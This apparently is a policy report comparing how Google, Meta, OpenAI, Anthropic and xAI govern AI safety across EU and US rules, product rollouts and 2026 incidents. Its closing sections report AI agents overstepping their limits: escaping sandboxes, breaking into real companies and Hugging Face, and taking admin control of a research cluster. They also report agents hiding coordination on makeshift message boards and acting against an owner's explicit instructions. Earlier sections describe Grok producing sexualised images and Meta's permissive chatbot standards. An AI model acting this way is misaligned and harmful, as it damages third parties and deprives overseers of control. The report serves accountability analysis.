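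Being a conglomerate probably doesn't explain any of this. Sattizahn, who had worked at Sony PlayStation and with people who had worked at Google, called Meta's deference to lawyers "pure Meta". His evidence about Google is second-hand, but the company's stricter vetting of DeepMind papers seems to have had more to do with competitors than with courts. Lawsuits probably explain more. The documents in the D.C. case date from just after federal courts combined many claims against Meta into one proceeding. Families have sued OpenAI since 2025 over ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers, so its lawyers now have a similar reason to worry about what its researchers write down.

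The privacy order and the lawsuits therefore give Meta opposite incentives. The order requires it to record the dangers it finds and the safeguards it rejects, but in a lawsuit that record could help convince a jury that Meta knew about the harm. A company that fears a jury more than a regulator will prefer not to test for dangers unless a law requires it to.

### Rules that apply to all five companies

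Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks) to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

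A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Of the two big conglomerates, Google signed all of it and Meta refused. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance some other way.

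Signatories to the code's safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money and compute, and not to retaliate against workers who take concerns to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's Superalignment team could have benefited from such a rule in 2024, although the code leaves companies considerable room to decide how many resources are enough.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on the risks of each new model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

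The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a lab inside Alphabet would meet it even if the lab sold nothing. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, so it would have avoided the heavier duties if the law had started a year earlier. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

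SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks. A developer can't punish them for going to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they reasonably believe that the company poses a substantial danger of catastrophe or has broken the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the person each month what they have done about the report. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so Meta's headset researchers would have had to rely on ordinary whistleblower law.

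Illinois has added audits for developers above a revenue threshold. Audits could fix a weakness in California's SB 53, under which companies mostly report on themselves. How much they help will depend on what the auditors can see and who can dismiss them, and Meta's privacy order shows one way to protect them. The revenue threshold exempts small firms, as California's test does, but a very capable lab with few customers could also fall below it if the law ignored its owner's income.

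### What an EU fine could cost

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so a 3% ceiling is about $138 million. Alphabet reported 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion, which gives a ceiling of $12.1 billion, nearly 90 times as high. The table also includes Meta and uses each company's 2025 results.

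| Company | Revenue | Highest fine | Profit or loss | Fine compared with profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $402.8bn | $12.1bn | Net profit of $132.2bn | 9% of the profit |
| Meta | $201.0bn | $6.0bn | Net profit of $60.5bn | 10% of the profit |
| Anthropic | $4.6bn | $0.14bn | Operating loss of $8.1bn | Adds 1.7% to the loss |

The fine would equal about 33 days of Alphabet's profit. Anthropic had no profit, and the fine would have cost it less than the $200 million Pentagon contract it gave up. The table gives Anthropic's operating loss because accounting items inflate its net loss.

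The figures for Alphabet and Meta assume that the Commission counts the turnover of the whole group. If it does, a parent company can't limit its fine by housing its AI work in a lab with little revenue of its own, which removes part of the judgment-proof problem. If the Commission counted only the unit that builds the models, the maximum fine for Google could fall to a small fraction of $12.1 billion.

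The low ceiling on fines for Anthropic won't last. If its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion. That is more than the company's operating losses for the first nine months of 2026, which totaled about $1.26 billion.

These are maximum fines, and the Commission would have to weigh how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. Law360's *In re* puts Meta's 2026 settlement with 29 states over social media addiction at $17.1 billion, nearly three times the company's EU ceiling. Meta's lawyers therefore have more reason to worry about documents that plaintiffs could use than about an EU fine.

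### What a stock exchange listing adds

A listed company in the United States must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and its chief executive must personally certify them. It must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material, meaning important to investors. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements, including statements about safety. Federal law also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so an evaluator at Anthropic who knew that a public claim about testing was false now has one more authority to report it to.

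These rules are weaker for a lab inside a conglomerate because they cover only events that are material to the whole company. An accident that cost $1 billion would equal more than a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's. Anthropic would almost certainly have to tell investors about it, but Alphabet might not.

Listing could also bring the pressure Sattizahn described. If the share price falls after an accident, shareholders' lawyers will ask for internal memos in which safety staff warned about it. The company's own lawyers may then start to review such memos before staff send them. There is no public evidence that this has happened at Anthropic.

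On paper, the compliance gap between large technology companies and stand-alone AI developers is closing. The EU and California apply the same duties to all five companies, and the FTC is now investigating AI companies of both kinds. Anthropic must meet the same disclosure rules as Alphabet, and OpenAI will have to if it goes public in 2027. Some of the convergence comes from Meta doing less, as it has handed much of its review work to software.

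The conglomerates still employ people who have run product reviews for a decade, and Meta has an outside assessor whom its managers can't dismiss. Anthropic is now public, but its financial controls will take time to catch up. A newly listed company doesn't have to publish its managers' assessment of those controls until its second annual report, which for Anthropic means early 2028.

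## How far a safety rule reaches across products

Review boards and laws protect people only if they change the products people use. A safety rule's reach is the number of people it would affect if everyone applied it. Its fidelity is how often it still works as intended when someone uses the product. The managers of each product can change, postpone or forget a rule.

A safety rule can fail at each step between the lab and the user, and small failure rates add up. If there are five steps and the rule gets through each one 95% of the time (an invented figure), it will work only about 77% of the time. Among a billion users who each need the rule once, it would fail for about 226 million. With three steps, it would fail for about 143 million.

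### From the model to the person using it

Several groups of staff handle a rule that, for example, a chatbot must not have romantic conversations with children. Researchers train the model to decline such conversations. Policy staff write the rule into a usage policy, which sets out what people may do with the model. Each app's managers decide how to apply the rule, for example by estimating users' ages. Lawyers and managers may relax or tighten it in particular countries, and enforcement staff look for conversations that break it.

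| Step | At Google | At OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Google DeepMind | Research and safety staff |
| Writing the usage policy | Trust and Safety, with lawyers and policy staff | Policy staff, with lawyers |
| Fitting the rule to a product | Managers of the Gemini app, Search, Workspace, Android and YouTube | Managers of ChatGPT or Claude, or a business customer |
| Making local exceptions | Lawyers and product managers | Lawyers and product managers |
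| Enforcing the rule | Trust and Safety, and staff in each product | Trust and safety staff, or a cloud company that resells the model |

Companies seldom publish who approves what, so the table relies partly on job titles, reorganisations and public policies. Google has a single policy on prohibited uses of generative AI for all its products, but the policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, so someone working on each product still has to decide what qualifies.

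Since August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu has overseen both the Gemini models and the Gemini app, so he can settle disputes between the people who train the model and those who run the app. He doesn't run Search, Workspace, Android or YouTube. The central Trust and Safety department covers all of them, but if it disagreed with both DeepMind and the head of a large product, the dispute could easily reach Sundar Pichai. The responsibility team, now in global affairs, can warn these groups about a model but doesn't run any of the products.

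A bad decision about a model can also spread widely. In 2024 Google paused Gemini's image generation because the model had sometimes replaced white people in historical scenes with people of other races, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Pichai called the images "completely unacceptable". Attempts to make the model's pictures more diverse had gone too far, and no manager of a separate app could have fixed the problem alone.

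### How many people Google can reach

The Gemini app passed one billion monthly users on 11 August 2026, up from 650 million the previous October. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) counts it as Google's fourteenth product to reach that size, after products such as Search, Gmail, Android, Chrome and YouTube. AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Search, has also passed one billion, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results, had more than two billion monthly users in 2025.

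These figures overlap heavily because the same person may use Gmail, Search and Gemini, so adding them up would exaggerate how many people a Google rule could protect. The figures still show that a rule covering only the Gemini app would miss many of the people who see Gemini's output, since Gemini models also write the summaries in Search.

### A watermark that held

Google's clearest success is SynthID, a watermark that people can't see or hear but software can detect. According to PPC Land, DeepMind first offered it to a small group of cloud customers in August 2023 and extended it to text and video in May 2024. Google counted more than 10 billion marked items in May 2025. A year later, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (Richardson and Kohli, 2026) reported more than 100 billion marked images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. The two counts may cover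 different kinds of content, so the tenfold growth is approximate.

The watermark is applied consistently across products because Google adds it when the model produces the image or sound, so a manager at YouTube or Workspace doesn't have to interpret a policy or remember to switch it on. Laurie Richardson, who runs Trust and Safety, and Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president at DeepMind, made the announcement, so it came from both of the groups that a rule at Google usually has to pass through.

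Competitors have adopted SynthID too. OpenAI added it to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao as partners, with Apple to follow. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses the watermark alongside signed metadata, a record attached to the file of who made it and how. Metadata carries more detail, but a screenshot or an upload can remove it, and the watermark is more likely to survive. Safety work that a conglomerate paid for therefore now covers a stand-alone developer's users.

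By May 2026 users had checked for the watermark 50 million times in the Gemini app, about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Google has since added checking to Search and Chrome and opened its detector to everyone. According to the European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight, people have built tools that they say remove the watermark. Even without such tools, a missing mark would prove little, because other companies' models may not add one. OpenAI's own checking tool reports no conclusion when it finds nothing.

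The rule to use SynthID was also easy to keep, because the watermark takes almost nothing away from a product and few people would leave Gemini over a mark they can't see. A rule that makes a product slower, duller or less likely to answer is harder for Google's safety staff to enforce.

### Health answers in Search

That harder test came in January 2026, when *The Guardian* found that Google's AI Overviews gave "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have read one, decided that her results were fine and skipped a follow-up appointment, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

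Google removed AI Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a nearly identical question about liver function. According to Android Authority, it removed them only for specific phrases that *The Guardian* had flagged, not for health searches in general. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reported that Google told the newspaper it doesn't comment on individual removals and works on broad improvements.

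Google has a general rule that AI Overviews should tell people when to seek expert advice on health questions. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that readers saw the warning only if they asked for more detail, and then in small type at the bottom. A warning placed there technically satisfies the rule but does little to help a reader who stops after the first paragraph.

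The problem extended beyond health, and again outsiders found it first. In August, the broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported that if a user wrote that she was alone with an Indian, Colombian or South African man, Google's summary sometimes suggested calling the emergency services. For a German or British man, it called the situation generally safe. Google admitted that the answers fell below its standards and promised a fix, according to NDTV's *'Call Police If You're Alone With An Indian Man?'*.

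The best independent measurement comes from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between March and April 2026 and compared each summary with the pages it cited (WashU, 2026). Overviews appeared for 13.7% of searches, and for nearly 65% of those that users would phrase as questions. The cited pages supported about 89% of the 98,020 claims. Another 7% didn't appear in the text the researchers could collect, and 4% contradicted it. The researchers treat this 11% as an upper limit on unsupported claims, because they couldn't fully capture forum posts and videos.

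These figures imply about 13 claims in an average overview. If the 11% of claims that were unsupported had been spread evenly, only about 22% of overviews would have had none, but 41.9% had none. The errors therefore seem to cluster in certain overviews, though differences in length would explain part of the gap. Google might be able to avoid many of the errors by withholding overviews in the kinds of search where they cluster.

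Google can probably already hold back summaries on sensitive subjects. In the study, overviews appeared for 39.9% of science searches and only 7.5% of political ones. Part of that difference may come from how people phrase political searches, but the researchers suspected undisclosed editorial choices. If they are right, Google made little use of this ability for health searches.

The study's accuracy check would also miss some harmful answers. The numbers in a liver-test summary could match a reliable page and still mislead a patient if the summary leaves out who they apply to.

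Few outsiders can measure harm of this kind. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the company and users have no way to report it. Courts may put some pressure on companies. In June a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google can afford many such rulings, but it also has more to lose from them than a smaller company because it publishes so many answers.

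Bad medical answers aren't limited to large technology companies. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports on a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". But people who open a chatbot have chosen to ask an AI, while Google shows AI summaries to people who came to search the web. When a company adds AI to a product people already use, its mistakes reach more people, as do its safety rules.

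### Meta's written rules for chatbots

Following a safety rule closely helps only if the rule is good. In August 2025 Reuters revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It told staff and contractors what chatbot behavior to accept when building and training Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about public figures if it added a disclaimer.

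According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, quotes spokesman Andy Stone as calling the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also admitted that Meta enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. So Meta had two contradictory sets of rules, and the people training the chatbots worked from the more permissive one.

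This weakens the case for compliance layers. Meta had more lawyers and reviewers than any stand-alone developer, and several departments reviewed and approved the document. The company removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them. Senator Edward Markey's office also pointed out in a letter that Meta left the rules alone until the report became public.

Some safety staff had objected much earlier. Emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit show that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that it wasn't "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a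 decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports that the filing contains nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so the evidence about him is second-hand. Stone called the selection misleading and pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and stop adults from creating under-age romantic partners. But a summary of one meeting records that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". If that summary is accurate, the safety staff lost most of the argument with Zuckerberg, the only person who could overrule every department.

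Meta's corrections came product by product:

| Date | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta deleted the passages on children and began retraining its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Meta's chatbots |
| January 2026 | Meta blocked teenagers from AI characters | Worldwide, but they kept the general assistant |
| July 2026 | Parents began to receive alerts if a teenager's chat with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide | Families using Instagram's supervision tools in the US, UK, Australia and Canada |
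| October 2026 | Parents could see the topics of their children's chats, but not the conversations | The Meta AI app |

Meta designed the alerts fairly carefully. A dedicated AI system flags a conversation, a person reviews it, and Meta alerts the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. More than 75 clinicians advised on how the chatbot should respond. But Meta promised in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) to extend the alerts to supervising parents elsewhere only by the end of the year, and a parent who has never turned on supervision gets none. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the October change, which came about nine months after Meta blocked the characters.

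Meta's internal tests suggest that a chatbot can often break its written rules. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor, testified in the New Mexico trial in February 2026 that Meta's chatbots broke the company's content policies in almost two-thirds of test cases. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, an Axios story, gives a failure rate of nearly 70% for protecting minors from sexual exploitation. Testers deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. Stone replied that the results had led Meta not to launch the product. If so, safety testing worked in that case.

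### Grok on X

A safety rule could reach across products more easily at xAI, which had owned both Grok and the social network X since March 2025, with Musk in control of both. In late December 2025 X made it easy for people to have Grok edit pictures others had posted. Users asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. These totals are rough because the group extrapolated them from a sample of 20,000 images.

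xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic images of real people and any sexualisation of children. The rule existed on paper, but neither the model nor the product enforced it.

X's first fixes were partial. On 9 January 2026 it limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered them to non-subscribers. About five days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to put them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block the creation of such images, but only in countries where they are illegal. After these changes, Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts by Reuters reporters, including some in which the reporters had told it that the person pictured didn't consent.

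Governments reacted unusually quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within about two weeks. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. The European Commission opened proceedings under its law on online platforms on 26 January.

Inside the company, researchers could have prevented the images by training the model to refuse, managers at X by leaving out the editing feature, and enforcement staff by shutting it off on the first day. All of them worked for Musk, and by then xAI's safety team had only a few members. Outside the company, Apple and Google could have removed X and Grok from their app stores, as three US senators asked, but they left both in place. Android therefore gave Google some power over a rival's product, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no such power.

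A stand-alone chatbot could have made the same images, but X let strangers request them under a woman's photograph and showed them to her followers.

### OpenAI's one big app

OpenAI has reached a conglomerate's scale with one main product, and says it has 1.2 billion weekly users. *Google's Gemini nears billion-user milestone* (Wynne, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that ChatGPT reached one billion monthly users in June. Both figures come from OpenAI, which plans to sell shares. Either ChatGPT has grown quickly since June or the figures measure different things.

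OpenAI's changes for teenagers show how a safety rule moves through a company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in how to end his life. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the claim that the chatbot gave him links to expert help but also advice and encouragement. OpenAI added parental controls in September. In December it added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In January 2026 it began to estimate ages from how people use their accounts. If an account seems to belong to someone under 18, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm, graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

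OpenAI's age-estimation rule covered most of ChatGPT at once because OpenAI didn't have to negotiate with the heads of a search engine and a video site, though the European Union got age estimation later. The rule's effectiveness depends on how accurately the system guesses users' ages. If 100 million users were under 18 and the system mistook one in ten for adults (both numbers are invented), 10 million minors would get the adult version. OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more of the uncertain cases as minors, but then more adults would have to send in selfies to prove their age.

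The rule doesn't automatically reach people who use OpenAI's models through another company's app. OpenAI usually can't estimate their ages because it sees only the app's requests. It can train the model to be careful and require the app's owner to protect minors, but the owner has to check users' ages.

### Selling Claude through rivals' clouds

Anthropic depends heavily on other companies to apply its safety rules. It bars anyone under 18 from its own app, but business customers may offer products built on Claude to minors if they add safeguards. Amazon, one of the cloud companies that resell Claude, has long told customers of Bedrock, its AI model service, that model developers can't see their prompts. If so, Anthropic's staff would have to rely on Amazon to notice misuse there.

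Rules that Anthropic trains into Claude carry over to other companies' products better than rules that depend on watching users, because the model refuses the same request whichever company sells it. These rules were a problem for the Pentagon because they still applied after the sale. Users can sometimes get past the training by rewording a forbidden request.

For a report published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate asked ten chatbots to help plan violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused and the only one that tried to dissuade the attacker, according to The New Republic (2026). The other was Snapchat's My AI, which Snap has built on models from OpenAI and Google. A company can therefore make its product more careful than its model suppliers' own chatbots. It can also make the product less careful, and a single test of violent requests can't show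 how Claude behaves inside thousands of other companies' products.

Anthropic's strongest sanction against a customer that breaks its rules is to cut it off, which is much harder to do with a large firm than a small one. The New Republic reports that two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. At the third-quarter 2026 rate, that would average around $1.7 billion a quarter from each. Safety staff who wanted to suspend either client would be asking the company to give up far more money than the Pentagon contract was worth.

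Google gives away a family of smaller models called Gemma, which people can download, alter and run on their own computers. Pichai and Hassabis put the total at more than 900 million downloads, though one person may account for many of them. Google can train Gemma to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but it can't stop a user from training the refusals out, and no one can cut off a person who already has a copy.

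## How the companies handled the agent incidents of 2026

A company can lose control of a model it hasn't released. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Most of the break-ins happened while evaluators were testing how well the models could hack.

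The four companies had hired the same testing firm, Irregular, and the same mistake led to incidents at all of them. Irregular gives a model a fictional company to break into and a piece of hidden information to find. The test computers should have been offline but had an internet connection, so some models found real companies and broke into those instead. Because the firm and the mistake were the same, the incidents come unusually close to a controlled comparison of the companies.

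OpenAI also had a much more serious incident in July, when its agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and then attacked Hugging Face. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its Irregular case separately on 4 August.

| Company | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim or a government | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
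|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 9 to 13 July | Early signs in late May; made the link on 20 July | 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | The victim |
| OpenAI (Australian Medicare portal) | June | Unclear | September | By 16 November at the latest | Unclear |
| Anthropic (Irregular tests) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta (Irregular test) | Unclear | Probably late July, from Irregular | Unclear | 5 August | The press |
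| Google (Irregular test) | May | End of July, from Irregular | Told "authorities", date unclear | 18 September | The press |
| xAI | No known test incident | | | | |

### Who spoke first

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had identified all three of its incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

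Irregular hadn't known about the open connection either. It told all the affected labs in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta and Google therefore probably learned about their incidents because Anthropic had searched its own records.

Meta confirmed its incident only after The Information reported it. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a "full retrospective" without giving a date. Anthropic's incidents had the same cause, but the company wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It listed precautions it could have taken itself, such as checking every internet connection before a test and watching the logs during it. The difference is partly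 tone, but a company that blames its contractor has less reason to change its own procedures.

Google said nothing in public for about seven weeks. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026), relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company spoke only when the newspaper asked. By Google's account, Gemini guessed a password in one case and used login details from public web pages in the other two, and it stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google argued that it had no need to announce anything because nobody had been harmed, and compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that runs a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them, whereas these three companies had presumably invited nobody. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity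 firm* adds that Google notified authorities, but not which ones or when.

The two stand-alone developers announced their Irregular incidents themselves, while the two conglomerates confirmed theirs after a reporter had found out. This fits the idea that a break-in of this size is a minor matter to a company with Google's or Meta's other businesses. But a pair picked at random from the four companies would be the two stand-alone developers one time in six. The developers may also have had other reasons to disclose. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so keeping a second incident quiet would have been risky. Anthropic could present its incidents as milder than OpenAI's, and its post did so at some length.

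### Eight weeks of warning at OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after that announcement, OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public that its models were involved, one day after it had made the link. That one-day gap makes OpenAI look quickest in the table, but some of its staff had seen the behaviour that led to the attack long before.

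OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sequence of events. In May, agents in training found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages and reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the store, and the company restarted its hacking tests. The leaders of that response didn't know that the agents had been using the store as a message board. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

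About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public disclosure. OpenAI's problem was mainly that what one team saw didn't reach the people who could have kept the tests switched off. The company also had a tool that reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, which it used on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

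OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate independently. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the sightings in May and the events of 19 July, when agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Outsiders know about the slowest part of the company's response only because OpenAI described it. That account is probably accurate, because it embarrasses the company, but it may not be complete. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about a review that would include all its transcripts.

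OpenAI took longer to tell governments. Its agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the company told the Australian government in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California later alleged the models had obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the research lab Transluce traced failed attempts to hack Canada's national archive to 28 May and 9 June, and told the Canadian government on 28 September. Transluce doesn't confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company.

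### What each company stopped

OpenAI had the worst incident and halted more work than any other company. On 19 July it began to shut down the test runs. It later quarantined the research model mainly responsible. In August it imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company said the work cost it a significant amount of money and caused significant delay.

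OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that is true and the alert counted as severe, the new rule failed less than a month after OpenAI announced it.

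Later that month the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several US government websites, and the next day it announced a wider pause in training its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions, and ABC News reports that the company delayed it because of concerns from its own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, publicly defended the decision. This is one of the clearest cases at any of the five companies of safety findings holding back a major model. The decision was easier because customers could already use GPT-6 Astra and a release that went wrong would have come during a federal investigation.

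Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began and before it had confirmed any break-ins. On 31 August it disclosed that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It took both steps quickly and voluntarily, even though in February it had dropped its formal promise to pause. Neither step paused model building as a whole. Halting a dangerous-capability evaluation removes one risk but creates another, because a company that keeps training without the tests knows less about what its next model can do.

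Meta announced an investigation, and Google said its safeguards had worked. Neither company is known to have stopped any tests or training in response. Meta released its Muse agent five weeks after confirming the break-in. The release had been delayed for some months, which Mark Zuckerberg attributed to safety.

The two companies that announced pauses were the ones without a parent company, even though a parent with other income should make a pause easier to afford. The severity of the incidents explains part of this. Gemini stopped by itself each time, whereas one Claude model carried on in all four runs in which it had recognised that its target was real. Meta's incident is closer to Anthropic's, because Meta's model reportedly altered the victim's internal systems. Meta still had a reasonable excuse for not pausing, because Irregular knew about the fault by the time Meta learned about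 the incident, and by early August Irregular was telling reporters that nothing remained to fix.

### Who made the decisions

The published accounts rarely name anyone. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main posts use "we" throughout, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety researcher, a security manager or the chief executive ordered the first halts. Anthropic's reviewers either had the authority to stop the evaluations themselves or got an answer within hours.

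At OpenAI, safety staff had little influence over the tests in July but apparently a good deal over GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The concerns came from researchers, and Jain had the standing to speak for the company about them. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee took part. Mia Glaese would have been in charge of both the people who built the model and those who objected to it, and the objectors prevailed.

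Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, who works outside DeepMind, gave the company's public explanation. She said that the model had believed the websites were part of its test and had acted appropriately. Google treated the incident as a closed security matter, and no one from DeepMind's safety councils or responsibility team has commented on it publicly.

An unnamed spokesperson spoke for Meta. A break-in during a contractor's test may not fall under Meta's safety framework, in which case the Director of Alignment and Risk would have had no formal say.

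### Why xAI's silence proves nothing

xAI hasn't disclosed any comparable incident in testing. The closest thing to one concerns a product. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* relays a report by NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents. NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into applications on its employees' accounts. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts succeeded, and NewCore has a commercial reason to make agents look dangerous.

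xAI's silence could mean that it had no break-ins, or just as easily that nobody looked, which would be unsurprising at a company with so few safety staff. Outsiders have also looked less. Эксперт's *Топ-5 киберугроз* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, as the companies whose work METR studied in February and March 2026. Press accounts of Irregular's tests don't mention xAI either, perhaps because it wasn't a customer. Elon Musk publicly backed Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down, but he hasn't published a review of his own models' test runs.

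Such incidents are hard to find. Only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic searched involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A company that read 1,000 similar transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one, and a company that read 10,000 would have had about a 35% chance. Anthropic also searched only hacking evaluations, so it wouldn't have caught an incident on 18 July in which a Claude model, practising tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, and disclosed the false tip in October.

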